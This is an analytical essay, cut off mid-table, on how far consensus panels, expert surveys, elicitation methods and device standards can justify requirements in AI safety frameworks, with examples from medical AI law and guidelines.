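# What Kind of Evidence Should Justify a Requirement in an AI Safety Framework

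## What has to be true for a safety requirement to be justified?

An AI safety framework is a document that sets out what developers or users of AI must or should do to keep risk acceptable. It may be a law, a professional guideline or a company's own policy. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) uses the term only for policies in which AI companies explain how they will keep catastrophic risks from their most capable models at an acceptable level. The broader definition used here includes laws and clinical guidelines because they too consist largely of requirements, which are statements that somebody must or should do something.

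One such requirement is that a clinician review every recommendation an AI system makes about a patient. Texas has a similar law, *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 1, 2025. It allows health care practitioners to use AI to suggest a diagnosis or course of treatment if they review all records created with AI, in line with Texas Medical Board standards. Practitioners must also tell patients about the AI, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one. A review rule like this can prevent very little harm even though it sounds prudent and few people would object to it.

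The review is the control, meaning the measure that the requirement calls for. *Control*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces the definition in the risk management standard ISO 31000, which says that a control is a measure that maintains or modifies risk. According to a note to the definition, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". So under this definition, a control can be in place without reducing risk.

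The harm outcome is the injury or loss that the control should prevent, in this case an injury to a patient who received bad advice. Injuries are hard to count and harder to trace to a cause, so researchers often measure a surrogate outcome, which is easier to observe and stands in for the harm. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test from 100 cases that general physicians had sent to specialists. Three physicians rated each of the 4,249 possible actions across these cases for benefit and harm, and the researchers scored AI systems' advice against those ratings. Depending on the model, the advice had potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. No patient acted on the advice, so these figures reflect the harm experts foresaw, which is a reasonable surrogate for actual injury.

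The same test also illustrates the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the control. Wu and colleagues scored a hypothetical doctor who does nothing, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. A system that errs badly in a quarter of cases therefore looks rather useful compared with no advice, even though it looks alarming compared with a perfect specialist. The review rule should be compared with what clinicians would do without it, and many of them would read the AI's advice before acting on it anyway.

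### The chain of claims

For the review rule to make patients safer at an acceptable price, five things have to hold:

1. The risk is real: AI recommendations do injure patients, or would.
2. People comply: clinicians carry out the review.
3. The control stops the relevant failures: a clinician who reviews a bad recommendation notices the problem and corrects it.
4. Those failures cause a meaningful share of the harm.
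5. The control adds no greater harm or cost of its own.

Evidence that a risk exists does not establish the other conditions for a requirement. The ratings from Wu and colleagues are decent evidence that AI advice can be dangerous, but they don't measure whether a busy clinician reads the advice carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes separate gaps in knowledge about how to measure emerging risks, how far anyone can mitigate them in real-world conditions, and how to get mitigations adopted.

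Compliance can be hard to observe. Since July 2023 New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias and to post the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 posted audits. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool falls under the law, so a missing audit may mean a violation, an exempt tool or no tool at all. Official checks have not resolved this uncertainty. In a December 2025 audit, the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Compliance with a medical review rule is similarly hard to observe, since a signature on a record doesn't show whether the person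 who approved it read it.

The required control has to stop the failure, and there is some evidence that human review does. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The effect is large, but it comes from transcription, where the clinician knows what was said. The evidence for other controls is weaker. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) examines policies that rely on system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and concludes that these policies assume a degree of stability and control that research does not consistently support.

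People most easily forget to check how much of the harm a requirement addresses. In the cases that Wu and colleagues used, more than 80% of severe errors were omissions, where the AI left out something the patient needed. A reviewer who only checked what the AI had written could catch less than a fifth of the severe errors, however careful the check. The true share of omissions may be lower, since Wu and colleagues note that their automated grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the advice implied it without stating it. A reviewer can also look for omissions, but recognising what is absent is harder, as *For the record* also notes.

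Review also takes clinicians' time. In simulation, they took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note, which comes to an hour and a half for twenty notes a day. The fair comparison is with the time needed to write those notes from scratch, and AI drafts do not always save time. In one live deployment covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, Tai-Seale and colleagues examined 10,679 replies to patients and found that physicians with access to AI drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. Reviewers can also discard good advice. In a randomised study of 101 physicians, Wu and colleagues found that those with an AI assistant did better than those without, but often left out appropriate recommendations that the assistant had given them. The study tested access to AI rather than compulsory review, so it cannot be used to estimate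 how much good advice would be lost under the Texas rule.

### A worked example

The middle links multiply. Suppose that patients in some health system suffer 1,000 injuries a year in care that involves AI advice, and that 40% of these, or 400, come from the kind of bad recommendation that a review could catch. Clinicians comply 80% of the time, so 320 of the 400 meet a reviewer. The review stops half of the failures it meets. It therefore prevents 160 injuries:

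0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16

With these invented numbers, the requirement reduces harm by 16%, before side effects. The same calculation applies to other requirements. None of the three inputs looks hopeless on its own; most regulators would be pleased with 80% compliance, for example.

If the risk is twice as large, with 2,000 injuries instead of 1,000, the review prevents 320 of them, which is still a 16% reduction. Stronger evidence of danger can justify a more burdensome control if the control works, but it doesn't make the control more effective. The share of harm that the rule covers also limits how much it can prevent. Even with perfect compliance and reviewers who made no mistakes, 600 of the original 1,000 injuries would still occur.

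The requirement's effect can be much smaller still, because some reviews would have happened without it. If 60% of recommendations would have received the same review without any law, the requirement adds only 20 percentage points of review, and its effect is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 4%. The control still prevents 160 injuries, but only 40 of those are prevented because of the law. Harm from side effects must also be subtracted. If the added reviews delay urgent treatment and cause 50 injuries, the law causes more injuries than it prevents.

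Slight overestimates at each link also compound. Someone who estimates the links at 80%, 50% and 40% when the true values are 60%, 30% and 20% expects a reduction of 16% and gets 3.6%. The multiplication also assumes that compliance is spread evenly across cases. If clinicians skip the review mostly on crowded nights, when bad advice is most likely to get through, the calculation will overstate the rule's benefit even if each average is accurate.

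### Four grounds for a requirement

People who write frameworks mostly draw on four kinds of support, and these reach different parts of the chain.

Perceived importance is how much respondents say a requirement matters. FUTURE-AI, an international consensus guideline for medical AI, rests largely on this kind of endorsement. Such ratings can show which risks people worry about, and perhaps whether those who must carry out a rule will accept it, which somewhat affects compliance, but they cannot show that a control stops failures. Even people who check AI output can badly misjudge its safety. *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 75% of 20 physicians found AI-drafted messages safe, yet 35% to 45% of the drafts with errors were sent unedited.

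Expert elicitation is a structured way to obtain experts' judgements, often as probabilities. It can address any link in the argument for a requirement if the question is specific to that link, such as "what share of bad recommendations would a reviewing clinician catch?" The value of the answer depends mostly on what the experts have observed. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* ranks agreement among experts below empirical evidence and treats even a consensus as weak support, since experts may share a bias.

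An argument by analogy borrows a control from another industry, such as the multiple layers of protection that aviation and nuclear power use in case one fails. The analogy mainly supports the claim that the control prevents failures, and only where failures arise in a similar way. AI developers also have less to draw on. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that other fields derive their safety requirements from established regulations and standards, which frontier AI does not yet have.

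A measured effect comes from comparing outcomes with and without the control. If the comparison is done in ordinary use and counts the harm itself, it can test compliance, mechanism and share of harm together, along with any side effects that show up as harm. A laboratory comparison on a surrogate outcome usually tests only one of these links. The fall in note errors from 63.6% to 7.8% is a measured effect, but it doesn't show how many patients those errors would have hurt.

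Researchers in AI safety see a shortage of measured effects on people. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. A policy manager at a non-profit said that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet", and an academic in governance saw very little evidence on how AI affects people. Bo and colleagues conclude that the field lacks human evidence both of harm at scale and of mitigations that work. The survey respondents wanted to do more research with human participants than they did, and they preferred field studies to laboratory ones. Given the chain above, that preference makes sense, because a laboratory study can show whether a reviewer catches an error but hardly whether a tired clinician reviews at all. Respondents rated lack of time as the biggest barrier, followed by lack of funding.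 One interviewee put the cost of a planned experiment at $300,000, while another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000.

This is itself expert opinion rather than a count of studies. The researchers recruited mainly through one conference, and they acknowledge that interview volunteers probably already favoured human research. Still, experts are well placed to see what their own literature lacks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar gap.

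### Requirements that do not rest on harm reduction alone

Some requirements would still be partly justified even if they prevented no injuries. In the statement of intent printed in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the sponsor of the Texas bill wrote that AI "should not replace the role of the physician" in medical records. The statement gives no figures on injuries that review would prevent, but such figures are hardly necessary because the claim is about who should be in charge. It has to be supported by an argument about professional roles or patients' rights. The relevant factual question is whether the physician actually makes the decision or only signs off on it.

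A requirement can also serve to make someone accountable. *Can AI Replace Doctors?* (Arizona State Law Journal, 2026) describes Arizona's H.B. 2175, which took effect on July 1, 2026. Before an insurer denies a claim as medically unnecessary, a medical director must exercise "independent medical judgement" and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. This may prevent wrongful denials. It also gives the patient a person who has to answer for the decision, which a patient might reasonably want even if the director always agreed with an algorithm. Evidence that the requirement serves this purpose would include how long directors spend on each case and whether they ever overturn a recommendation.

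New York's hiring law requires disclosure but sets no limit on how biased a tool may be. Published audits are supposed to let job seekers choose where to apply and push employers towards fairer tools. Such a law can succeed before anyone has measured a fall in discrimination, but only if the information appears and people can use it. The early results were poor by that test. Besides the 18 audits, the investigators found 13 of the notices that should tell applicants about the tool. Nearly all the posted audits showed ratios between groups' selection rates above 0.8, and American employment law customarily treats ratios below that level as a warning sign. But this may only be because employers with worse figures kept them private. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination or increased it.

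Most requirements serve more than one of these purposes, and a defender can switch from one to another when the evidence doesn't support the first. For example, a hospital may keep clinician review because patients deserve a doctor who takes responsibility, but it should not then treat the review in its risk assessment as though it caught half of the bad recommendations.

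## How do medical AI frameworks decide what to require?

Guidelines for medical AI commonly get their requirements from expert panels. Organisers collect candidate requirements from the literature, ask the panel to rate them and keep the ones that nearly everybody supports. Older rules require makers of medical devices to check that a product's safety measures work. Many AI tools fall under both, so a hospital may buy a product whose warning message has been tested with users and run it under a guideline whose recommendations were chosen by vote.

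### The Delphi process

In a Delphi process, the members of a panel rate a list of statements in repeated rounds, see how the group answered and may revise their own ratings. A typical study goes like this:

1. The organisers draft statements, usually from a review of the literature.
2. They recruit a panel and decide how much agreement will count as consensus.
3. Panel members rate every statement on their own, often anonymously, and add comments.
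4. The organisers report the group's answers, reword unclear statements and add new ones that members proposed.
5. The panel rates the revised list, and statements that reach the threshold go into the guideline.

The last two steps can repeat. Researchers commonly set the threshold between 70% and 80% and regard this as rigorous, according to *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models* (Seringa, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2026).

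Anonymous rating makes it harder for a senior figure to sway the others, and a second round lets panellists correct a misreading. But the organisers choose what the panel rates. They can ask how important, clear or practical a statement is, or how likely it is to prevent injuries.

### FUTURE-AI, from 55 drafts to 30 recommendations

Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues (2025) developed *FUTURE-AI*, a guideline for AI in healthcare, over 24 months using a modified Delphi process with eight rounds. The medical journal *BMJ* published it in February 2025.

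Eighteen people from European projects on AI for medical imaging wrote the first draft. They worked in groups of three, one group for each of the guideline's six principles (fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability). Each group read the literature and proposed six to ten practices. After removing overlaps, they had 55 draft recommendations.

The consortium then grew to 72 members, who rated each draft online on a five-point scale from absolutely essential to not important at all. They could also propose new wording, mergers and additions. Drafts with more than 90% agreement went forward, though the article's account of this round doesn't specify which ratings counted as agreement. The organisers discarded drafts that drew a lot of criticism, particularly those that named a specific method instead of a general aim. This left 22 recommendations and 16 points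 of dispute.

In the third round, members commented on the disputes. The organisers also widened the scope from medical imaging to all of healthcare, because they judged that most of the recommendations also applied there, and the list grew to 30. Members then assessed each recommendation for clarity, feasibility and relevance. They labelled each one "recommended" or "highly recommended", with separate labels for tools still in research and tools ready for patients. After a round of comments on the manuscript, 44 newcomers voted on every item and could answer "did not understand". Unclear wording was the main cause when they reached no clear agreement.

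Four online meetings in June 2023 dealt with the remaining disputes. In the final vote of 117 experts, every recommendation passed with less than 5% disagreement, mostly about whether an item should be recommended or highly recommended.

The panel judged importance, wording, clarity, feasibility, relevance and strength. Lekadir and colleagues describe no questions about how many injuries a practice would prevent or how often it would fail. For example, one member may call the recommendation to log how people use an AI tool essential because logs help investigators after an accident, another because regulators will want them, and a third because clinicians take more care when they know they are being recorded. Only the third reason is a claim about preventing injuries, and it could be wrong without changing the score much.

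The near-unanimous final vote is also less impressive than it looks. The organisers had already spent seven rounds removing or rewording whatever people objected to, as the method requires. Many of the voters had helped write the text, only some of the 44 newcomers took part in the final vote, and anyone who disliked the guideline had little reason to join its consortium. The vote does show that a large and varied group found the wording acceptable, which is useful to know before asking hospitals to follow the guideline.

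The early loss of specific methods matters more, I think, than any of the voting percentages.

People can test or object to a specific requirement, such as a second reading of every tenth scan. The final list includes "Establish mechanisms for human-AI interactions and oversight", which covers everything from a signature to a full second opinion. Few people would vote against that, and no experiment could show whether it works until somebody specifies the mechanism.

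### How the panel settled its disputes

One draft would have required third parties, rather than developers, to carry out clinical evaluations. Participants in the June 2023 meetings rejected this as impractical at scale, especially where resources are limited. Burden is a legitimate reason to reject a requirement, but whether it is too great depends on the benefit, and the published explanation includes no estimate of how many dangerous tools third parties would catch that developers would miss. If that number is large, third-party evaluation might still be worth requiring for the riskiest tools or in richer health systems.

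The panel also disagreed about testing AI tools against adversarial attacks, where someone deliberately alters an input, such as a scan, so that the AI misreads it. Many members considered this a cybersecurity matter, so the organisers grouped it with related concerns. Under data protection, the published guideline calls for manufacturers and hospitals to set up protections against such attacks and evaluate them regularly. This grouping settled where the item belonged, but did not establish how often anyone attacks medical AI or whether testing finds the weaknesses an attacker would use.

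A third dispute was over whether to evaluate a tool at several centres or at the local one, and the final list includes both. Developers should test on outside data or at multiple sites from the research stage, and show that the tool works locally before patients depend on it.

FUTURE-AI gives measures for privacy and security its strongest label, "highly recommended", even for research tools. The experts who chose that label can't have relied much on studies of medical language models. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 such studies and found that 143 measured accuracy, two measured privacy protection and none measured security. The label may well be right, since the review found a gap in reporting and no proof of poor performance.

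### Smaller panels and a survey

Seringa and colleagues ran a two-round online Delphi study on AI that uses patients' own reports of their health and data from devices such as smartwatches. In the final round, 27 panel members, 21 of them from Portugal, rated 63 items, and 55 reached the 80% threshold. The panel members rated how much they agreed with each recommendation, so the ratings again don't measure its effect on patients.

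An item needed 22 of 27 votes to enter the framework, and with so few voters, a single vote could decide the result. A recommendation to tell patients promptly about data breaches passed with exactly 22 votes, while one to publish information about the databases and statistical methods behind a model failed with 21. Other rejected items included a way for patients to contest AI-generated decisions, with 19 votes, and regular public reports on performance, with 18. The panel had eight members from technology companies and two patient representatives. Because the survey was fully anonymous, the researchers could not check whether disagreement was related to panelists' jobs.

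Eight items won every vote, and Seringa and colleagues suggest treating these as "non-negotiable minimum requirements" where resources are short. Items with 92% to 96% agreement would be high-priority aspirations. The trouble with this ranking is visible in three items on human oversight:

| What the item asks for | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Human oversight as part of AI systems, to guarantee accountability | 100% |
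| Review of AI-driven healthcare decisions by qualified professionals | 92.6% |
| Explainable outputs and human oversight in all healthcare decisions | 88.9% |

Support falls as the items become more demanding, although the last item may have lost votes because it also covers explanations. Under the proposed ranking, a hospital with little money would need some kind of "oversight", while review by a professional would be an aspiration. Agreement was probably unanimous because the wording commits no one to much. Seringa and colleagues do call for pilot studies that measure how the recommendations affect patients.

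*Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* (Su, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) has much better evidence of a problem. The researchers read the consent documents for 114 clinical trials involving AI and found that 58% did not disclose the type of AI or its intended use. Only 14% were both short and readable by the researchers' standards. In response, they drew up a checklist of 15 minimum requirements. Four experts, three in medicine and one in law, scored each requirement from 1 to 5 for necessity, clarity, feasibility and fit with ethical principles. Average scores ranged from 3.7 for the requirements on readability and accessibility to 4.9 for those on data governance.

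Four people can spot a confusing or unworkable item, but they can't establish that patients will understand a form that follows the checklist. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure comprehension, which they call the ultimate measure of consent quality. Researchers could test comprehension fairly cheaply by giving volunteers either an ordinary form or one that follows the checklist and asking them what the AI does.

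Surveys reach more people than panels but usually collect less detail from each person. Rao, Nwokemodo-Ihejirika and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes Toward Large Language Models in Health Care*, invited 22,918 subscribers to a mailing list on healthcare innovation and received 335 complete answers (1.46%). About 88% of respondents supported guidelines from professional organisations, and only 20% favoured self-regulation by technology companies. Two-thirds had no confidence in current oversight. More than two-thirds of respondents were senior physicians, which may help explain their preference for professional bodies.

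Rao and colleagues write that the findings reflect "stakeholder attitudes rather than evidence supporting any specific governance model", and that how the options compare in effectiveness remains an open question.

### What device rules ask for

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The current edition, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), also covers software that counts as a medical device. Manufacturers have to identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them and monitor whether the controls work. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk, since the standard doesn't specify a level. The standard has a separate clause on risks that the controls create.

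*Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (van Vroonhoven, 2022) explains that a manufacturer's plan must include activities to verify both that the risk controls are in place and that they are effective. Suppose an AI tool for reading scans shows a warning when the image is too poor to trust. To verify implementation, an engineer feeds it a blurred scan and checks that the warning appears. To verify effectiveness, somebody has to find out whether radiologists notice the warning and stop relying on the result. According to the consultancy Emergo by UL, both ISO 14971 and 2016 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allow manufacturers to verify effectiveness in some cases by watching test users to see whether the control prevents mistakes or gives people a chance to correct them.

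This is a real test of a control, which the consensus studies lack, but it usually measures a surrogate outcome, and the evidence can be weaker still. Vincins and O'Leary (2023) discussed warning labels in *ISO 14971:2019*, on a forum for regulatory specialists. O'Leary said a manufacturer could verify that a label works by trying it on a sample of users, or by taking it from a published standard and recording the standard's number and clause. The second method relies on an earlier committee's judgement, so even device rules allow some consensus in place of a test.

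In the European Union, ISO 14971 is a harmonised standard under the medical device regulation, so manufacturers can use it to support a claim of compliance. Van Vroonhoven finds no difference in content between the risk management requirements of the standard and those of the regulation. Casus Consulting describes how manufacturers also watch for injuries after a product goes on sale, partly to check that the risk controls remain effective. The EU's AI Act is set to add duties for high-risk systems, which include many healthcare applications. Matsuoka and colleagues list risk assessment, transparency, conformity and monitoring after sale among these duties.

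The FDA also follows AI devices through their whole life, according to Matsuoka and colleagues. Models that change after sale are particularly difficult, because a control that worked on last year's version may not work on this year's. Seringa and colleagues report that, under the FDA's approach, manufacturers specify the expected changes in advance and set out protocols for the risks those changes could bring.

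These rules require evidence about the device and the controls inside it, but not evidence that the rules themselves reduce injuries. A manufacturer can show in its file that its warning works on its users, but to learn whether ISO 14971 makes patients safer, someone would have to compare manufacturers who follow it with similar ones who don't. Similarly, where the law requires human oversight, a company can test the review screen in its product, but a legislator won't learn much from the result about review in general.

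FUTURE-AI resembles device rules more in what it asks of developers than in how its own recommendations were developed. Lekadir and colleagues want developers to compare a tool with the current standard of care and show that it does no harm, for instance through a randomised trial like the one Swedish researchers ran for AI-supported mammography. They also want developers to test whether a correction for bias improves fairness and how it affects accuracy. They intend the guideline to evolve with technology and feedback, and results from such tests would be a better basis for the next edition than another round of ratings.

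### The case for consensus

Panels gather practical knowledge that would otherwise stay scattered across hospitals and laboratories. In an article from the Champalimaud Foundation, Nikolaos Papanikolaou, who co-wrote FUTURE-AI, recalls that his team's early cancer-detection models reached 90% accuracy after training on small local datasets, then fell to 60% at a new hospital. After a later project pooled data from more than 13,000 patients at 13 institutions, models did much better in new places. Other things may also have changed between the projects, but an expert saw this happen, and it supports the recommendations to train on representative data and test on outside data. The five-point scale doesn't record the difference between his experience and a colleague's hunch, since both would be scored "very important". Organisers should therefore ask members what they have seen and publish the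 answers beside the scores.

Experts can also agree on requirements before anyone has run trials. A participant quoted in Children's National's *Global expert consensus defines first framework for building trustworthy AI* hoped the framework would help avoid problems before they affect patients. FUTURE-AI took two years to develop, which was long enough for a modest trial of one or two of its recommendations but not for trials of all thirty. Several of the recommendations hardly need a trial. Defining a tool's intended use takes little work, and without a definition no one could say whether the tool had failed. Logs and evaluation plans produce the data that later tests will need, so it makes sense to ask for them early.

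Adoption also matters. Lekadir and colleagues modelled their work on the FAIR principles for research data, which call for data that others can find, access, combine and reuse. Researchers and authorities adopted FAIR widely even though it offers less guidance on privacy and security. FAIR is a good precedent for requirements that work as conventions. If every hospital uses the same definition of heart failure, much of the benefit comes from the agreement itself, and a vote is decent evidence that people will go along with it. Agreement isn't enough to justify a yearly audit, because audits that miss the faults don't help even if every hospital has one.

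FUTURE-AI is already spreading in both roles. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, calls it an excellent source for extending the standard model that health systems use to assess new technology. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, finds that several of its practices translate "almost verbatim" into their duties, including periodic audits for declining performance and logs of AI predictions. The review describes the guideline as the work of 117 experts from 50 countries. A sonographer could easily take that number as evidence that audits and logs protect patients, but the experts agreed only that these practices were important.

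## What can expert surveys and forecasts say about which AI controls work?

Consensus panels for medical AI mostly rate how important a recommendation is. Researchers who work on general-purpose AI have asked experts more directly whether a given control would reduce a given risk. The answers measure perceived effectiveness, which is how much respondents agree that a control would work.

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues report the main survey of this kind in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). They invited 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Seventy-six completed the questionnaire, and another 29 started it but did not finish. Academics and non-profit staff made up about 80% of the final sample, and people from industry less than 8%.

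The respondents rated how far they agreed that each of 27 measures an AI developer could take would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Agreement was highest for incident reporting, in which companies disclose accidents, near misses and security threats to governments or other suitable recipients. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% agreed that it would help. The range was 70% to 86% for risk assessments before release, 62% to 87% for third-party audits before release, and 51% to 84% for filters on a model's inputs and outputs. When the experts each picked a combination of ten measures, almost two-thirds included third-party audits.

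These percentages are the share of experts who think a measure would reduce a risk, and they don't show how large a reduction those experts expect. If all 76 experts believed incident reporting would cut a risk by 2%, agreement would be 100%. If half of them believed another measure would cut it by 80% and the rest thought it useless, agreement would be only 50%, although the average expected reduction would be 40%.

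The choice of measures also favoured high scores. Uuk and colleagues used their own judgement to pick candidates from the literature, and their criteria included a plausible link to lower risk and past recommendations by experts. Experts will tend to rate measures chosen this way highly. Fifteen people at a workshop in California then rated an early list of 37 measures, which the researchers cut to 27. The list included no deliberately weak measure to test how readily respondents agreed with anything that sounded sensible.

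### What the respondents had to assume

Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. They wanted opinions on the measures themselves, separate from concerns about enforcement. That aim is reasonable, but the assumptions remove the question of compliance and much of the doubt about whether each measure would stop failures.

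In the invented example of clinicians reviewing AI advice, the review reduced harm by 16%. With full compliance, the reduction would be 20%. If "well executed" also means that reviewers miss nothing, it would be 40%, which is all the harm that a review could catch. A respondent following the instructions could therefore agree that clinician review is effective while expecting a much smaller benefit in an ordinary hospital.

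The assumption also affects the ranking, because some measures are harder to carry out well than others. In their comments, experts pointed out that auditors lack standard methods for evaluating models and need to be independent of the companies they audit. They also worried that companies assessing their own models would favour releasing them. Respondents who followed the instructions had to set most of these concerns aside when rating audits and risk assessments, which ranked near the top. Several participants complained that effectiveness depended on large "ifs", and Uuk and colleagues accept that the survey may have overestimated the practical impact of some measures.

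Low ratings are more informative than high ones under these conditions. A high rating shows only that a measure might be worth testing, but if specialists doubt that a measure would help even when everyone implements it properly, there is a good case for leaving it out. For example, techniques for making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge scored relatively poorly, and 8% of experts thought them not yet technically feasible.

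Uuk and colleagues also left out most questions of cost, and they warn that agreement that a measure is effective shouldn't be read as support for adopting it. They still named eight priority measures and argued that regulation should mandate independent audits and incident reporting. These recommendations may be good policy, but ratings of effectiveness can't establish that.

They wrote with the EU's Code of Practice in mind, which guides providers of general-purpose AI on complying with the AI Act. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the survey, also took part in work on the Code, although according to the paper the survey was earlier and unrelated. His involvement doesn't show that the Code's drafters relied on the ratings. Finding the same measures in the Code wouldn't show this either, because the survey took its list from government papers, company policies and voluntary commitments that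 the drafters could also read. Borrowing between surveys is easier to trace, since an earlier survey of experts is listed among the sources for more than half of the 27 measures.

### Agreement about what developers should do

In that earlier survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts about 50 practices for laboratories that aim to build artificial general intelligence, and 51 replied. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed that laboratories should follow each practice, and 4.6% disagreed.

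Respondents took a median of 11 minutes, or about 13 seconds a statement for anyone who answered all fifty. The researchers didn't ask for reasons, so the answers, like FUTURE-AI's ratings, don't show who expected a practice to prevent harm. On a scale from −2 to 2, "appropriate safety restrictions" on powerful models averaged 1.8, while two specific strategies, releasing a model in stages and releasing it only through a company's own interface, averaged 1.3 and 1.2. Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised agreement. They call this "a feature, not a bug", since others can work out the details once the general idea has support, but a control's effect depends on those details.

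In another survey, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts directly whether and how thresholds should be justified. These include capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. The survey collected answers from 166 experts in autumn 2024, though not everyone answered all 98 statements. The experts agreed that thresholds should be justified (1.42 on the same scale) but reached no consensus on how. They gave an average rating of 1.05 to basing capability thresholds on threat models, which describe how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and 0.61 to basing them on studies of how much AI improves people's performance. For thresholds set in terms of risk, they rated expert opinion 0.63, hardly more than cost-benefit analysis or standards from other industries.

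They also agreed that it is unclear which safeguards would be adequate for a given level of capability (1.13) and that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23). These answers are consistent with the confident ratings that Uuk and colleagues had collected a few weeks earlier from a different sample, because a measure can reduce a risk without reducing it enough. A company deciding whether to release a model has to know whether its safeguards are enough, and it can't learn that from experts choosing "agree" on a five-point scale.

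### Asking for probabilities

Structured elicitation can get closer to answering that question. The organiser names an outcome and a date, then asks each expert for two probabilities, one supposing that a control is in place and one supposing that it isn't. An expert who answers 2% without the control and 1.5% with it expects the control to remove a quarter of the risk. Another who answers 2% and 0.1% expects it to remove 95% of the risk, though both might have ticked "agree" in a survey.

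Many elicitation studies use repeated rounds, as the Delphi process does. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts first answer alone, then discuss their reasons, and then answer again. For each quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. Experts tend to be less overconfident when asked this way than when asked for a single number.

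The other advantage is that the organiser can check some answers against what happens, which isn't possible with a rating such as "very important". If someone gives a 90% probability to events that happen half the time, a record of their answers and the outcomes will show it.

### Weighting experts by their record

The mathematician Roger Cooke turned this idea into a procedure, known as the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. It goes like this:

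1. The analyst collects calibration questions in the experts' field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, and the experts do not.
2. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the low value, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one and a 5% chance that it lies above the high one.
3. The analyst counts where the true answers fell. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one below the low value, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above.
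4. The analyst calculates a calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much through bad luck. With N questions, observed shares s and expected shares p, the size of the miss is 2N × Σ s ln(s/p), and the analyst compares it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.
5. The analyst also calculates an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Without it, an expert could do well by giving ranges so wide that they were useless.
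6. The two scores multiplied together give the expert's weight. Anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets zero, and the analyst rescales the remaining weights to add up to 100%.
7. The analyst uses the weights to combine the experts' answers to the questions of real interest.

Suppose three experts answer 20 calibration questions and then estimate the share of attacks a new filter would stop. The cut-off is 0.05, and the information scores are invented.

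| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Weight | Mean estimate for the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 44% | 20% |
| B | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.0 | 56% | 30% |
| C | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0% | 80% |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but eight of the 20 true answers fell outside them, when only two should have. The simple average of the three estimates is 43%, while the weighted average is 0.44 × 20% + 0.56 × 30%, or about 26%. Expert B gets more weight than A, despite somewhat worse calibration, because B's ranges were more informative.

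Weighting experts by their answers to calibration questions is useful only to the extent that those questions resemble the real one. Someone who knows how many attacks last year's filters stopped can probably say something useful about next year's filters, but may have no special insight into whether those attacks would have killed anyone.

### Biological risk with and without safeguards

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, is the best-known survey of forecasts about AI safeguards. The researchers questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose, and how various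 conditions would change that probability.

| Condition | Median expert's probability for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

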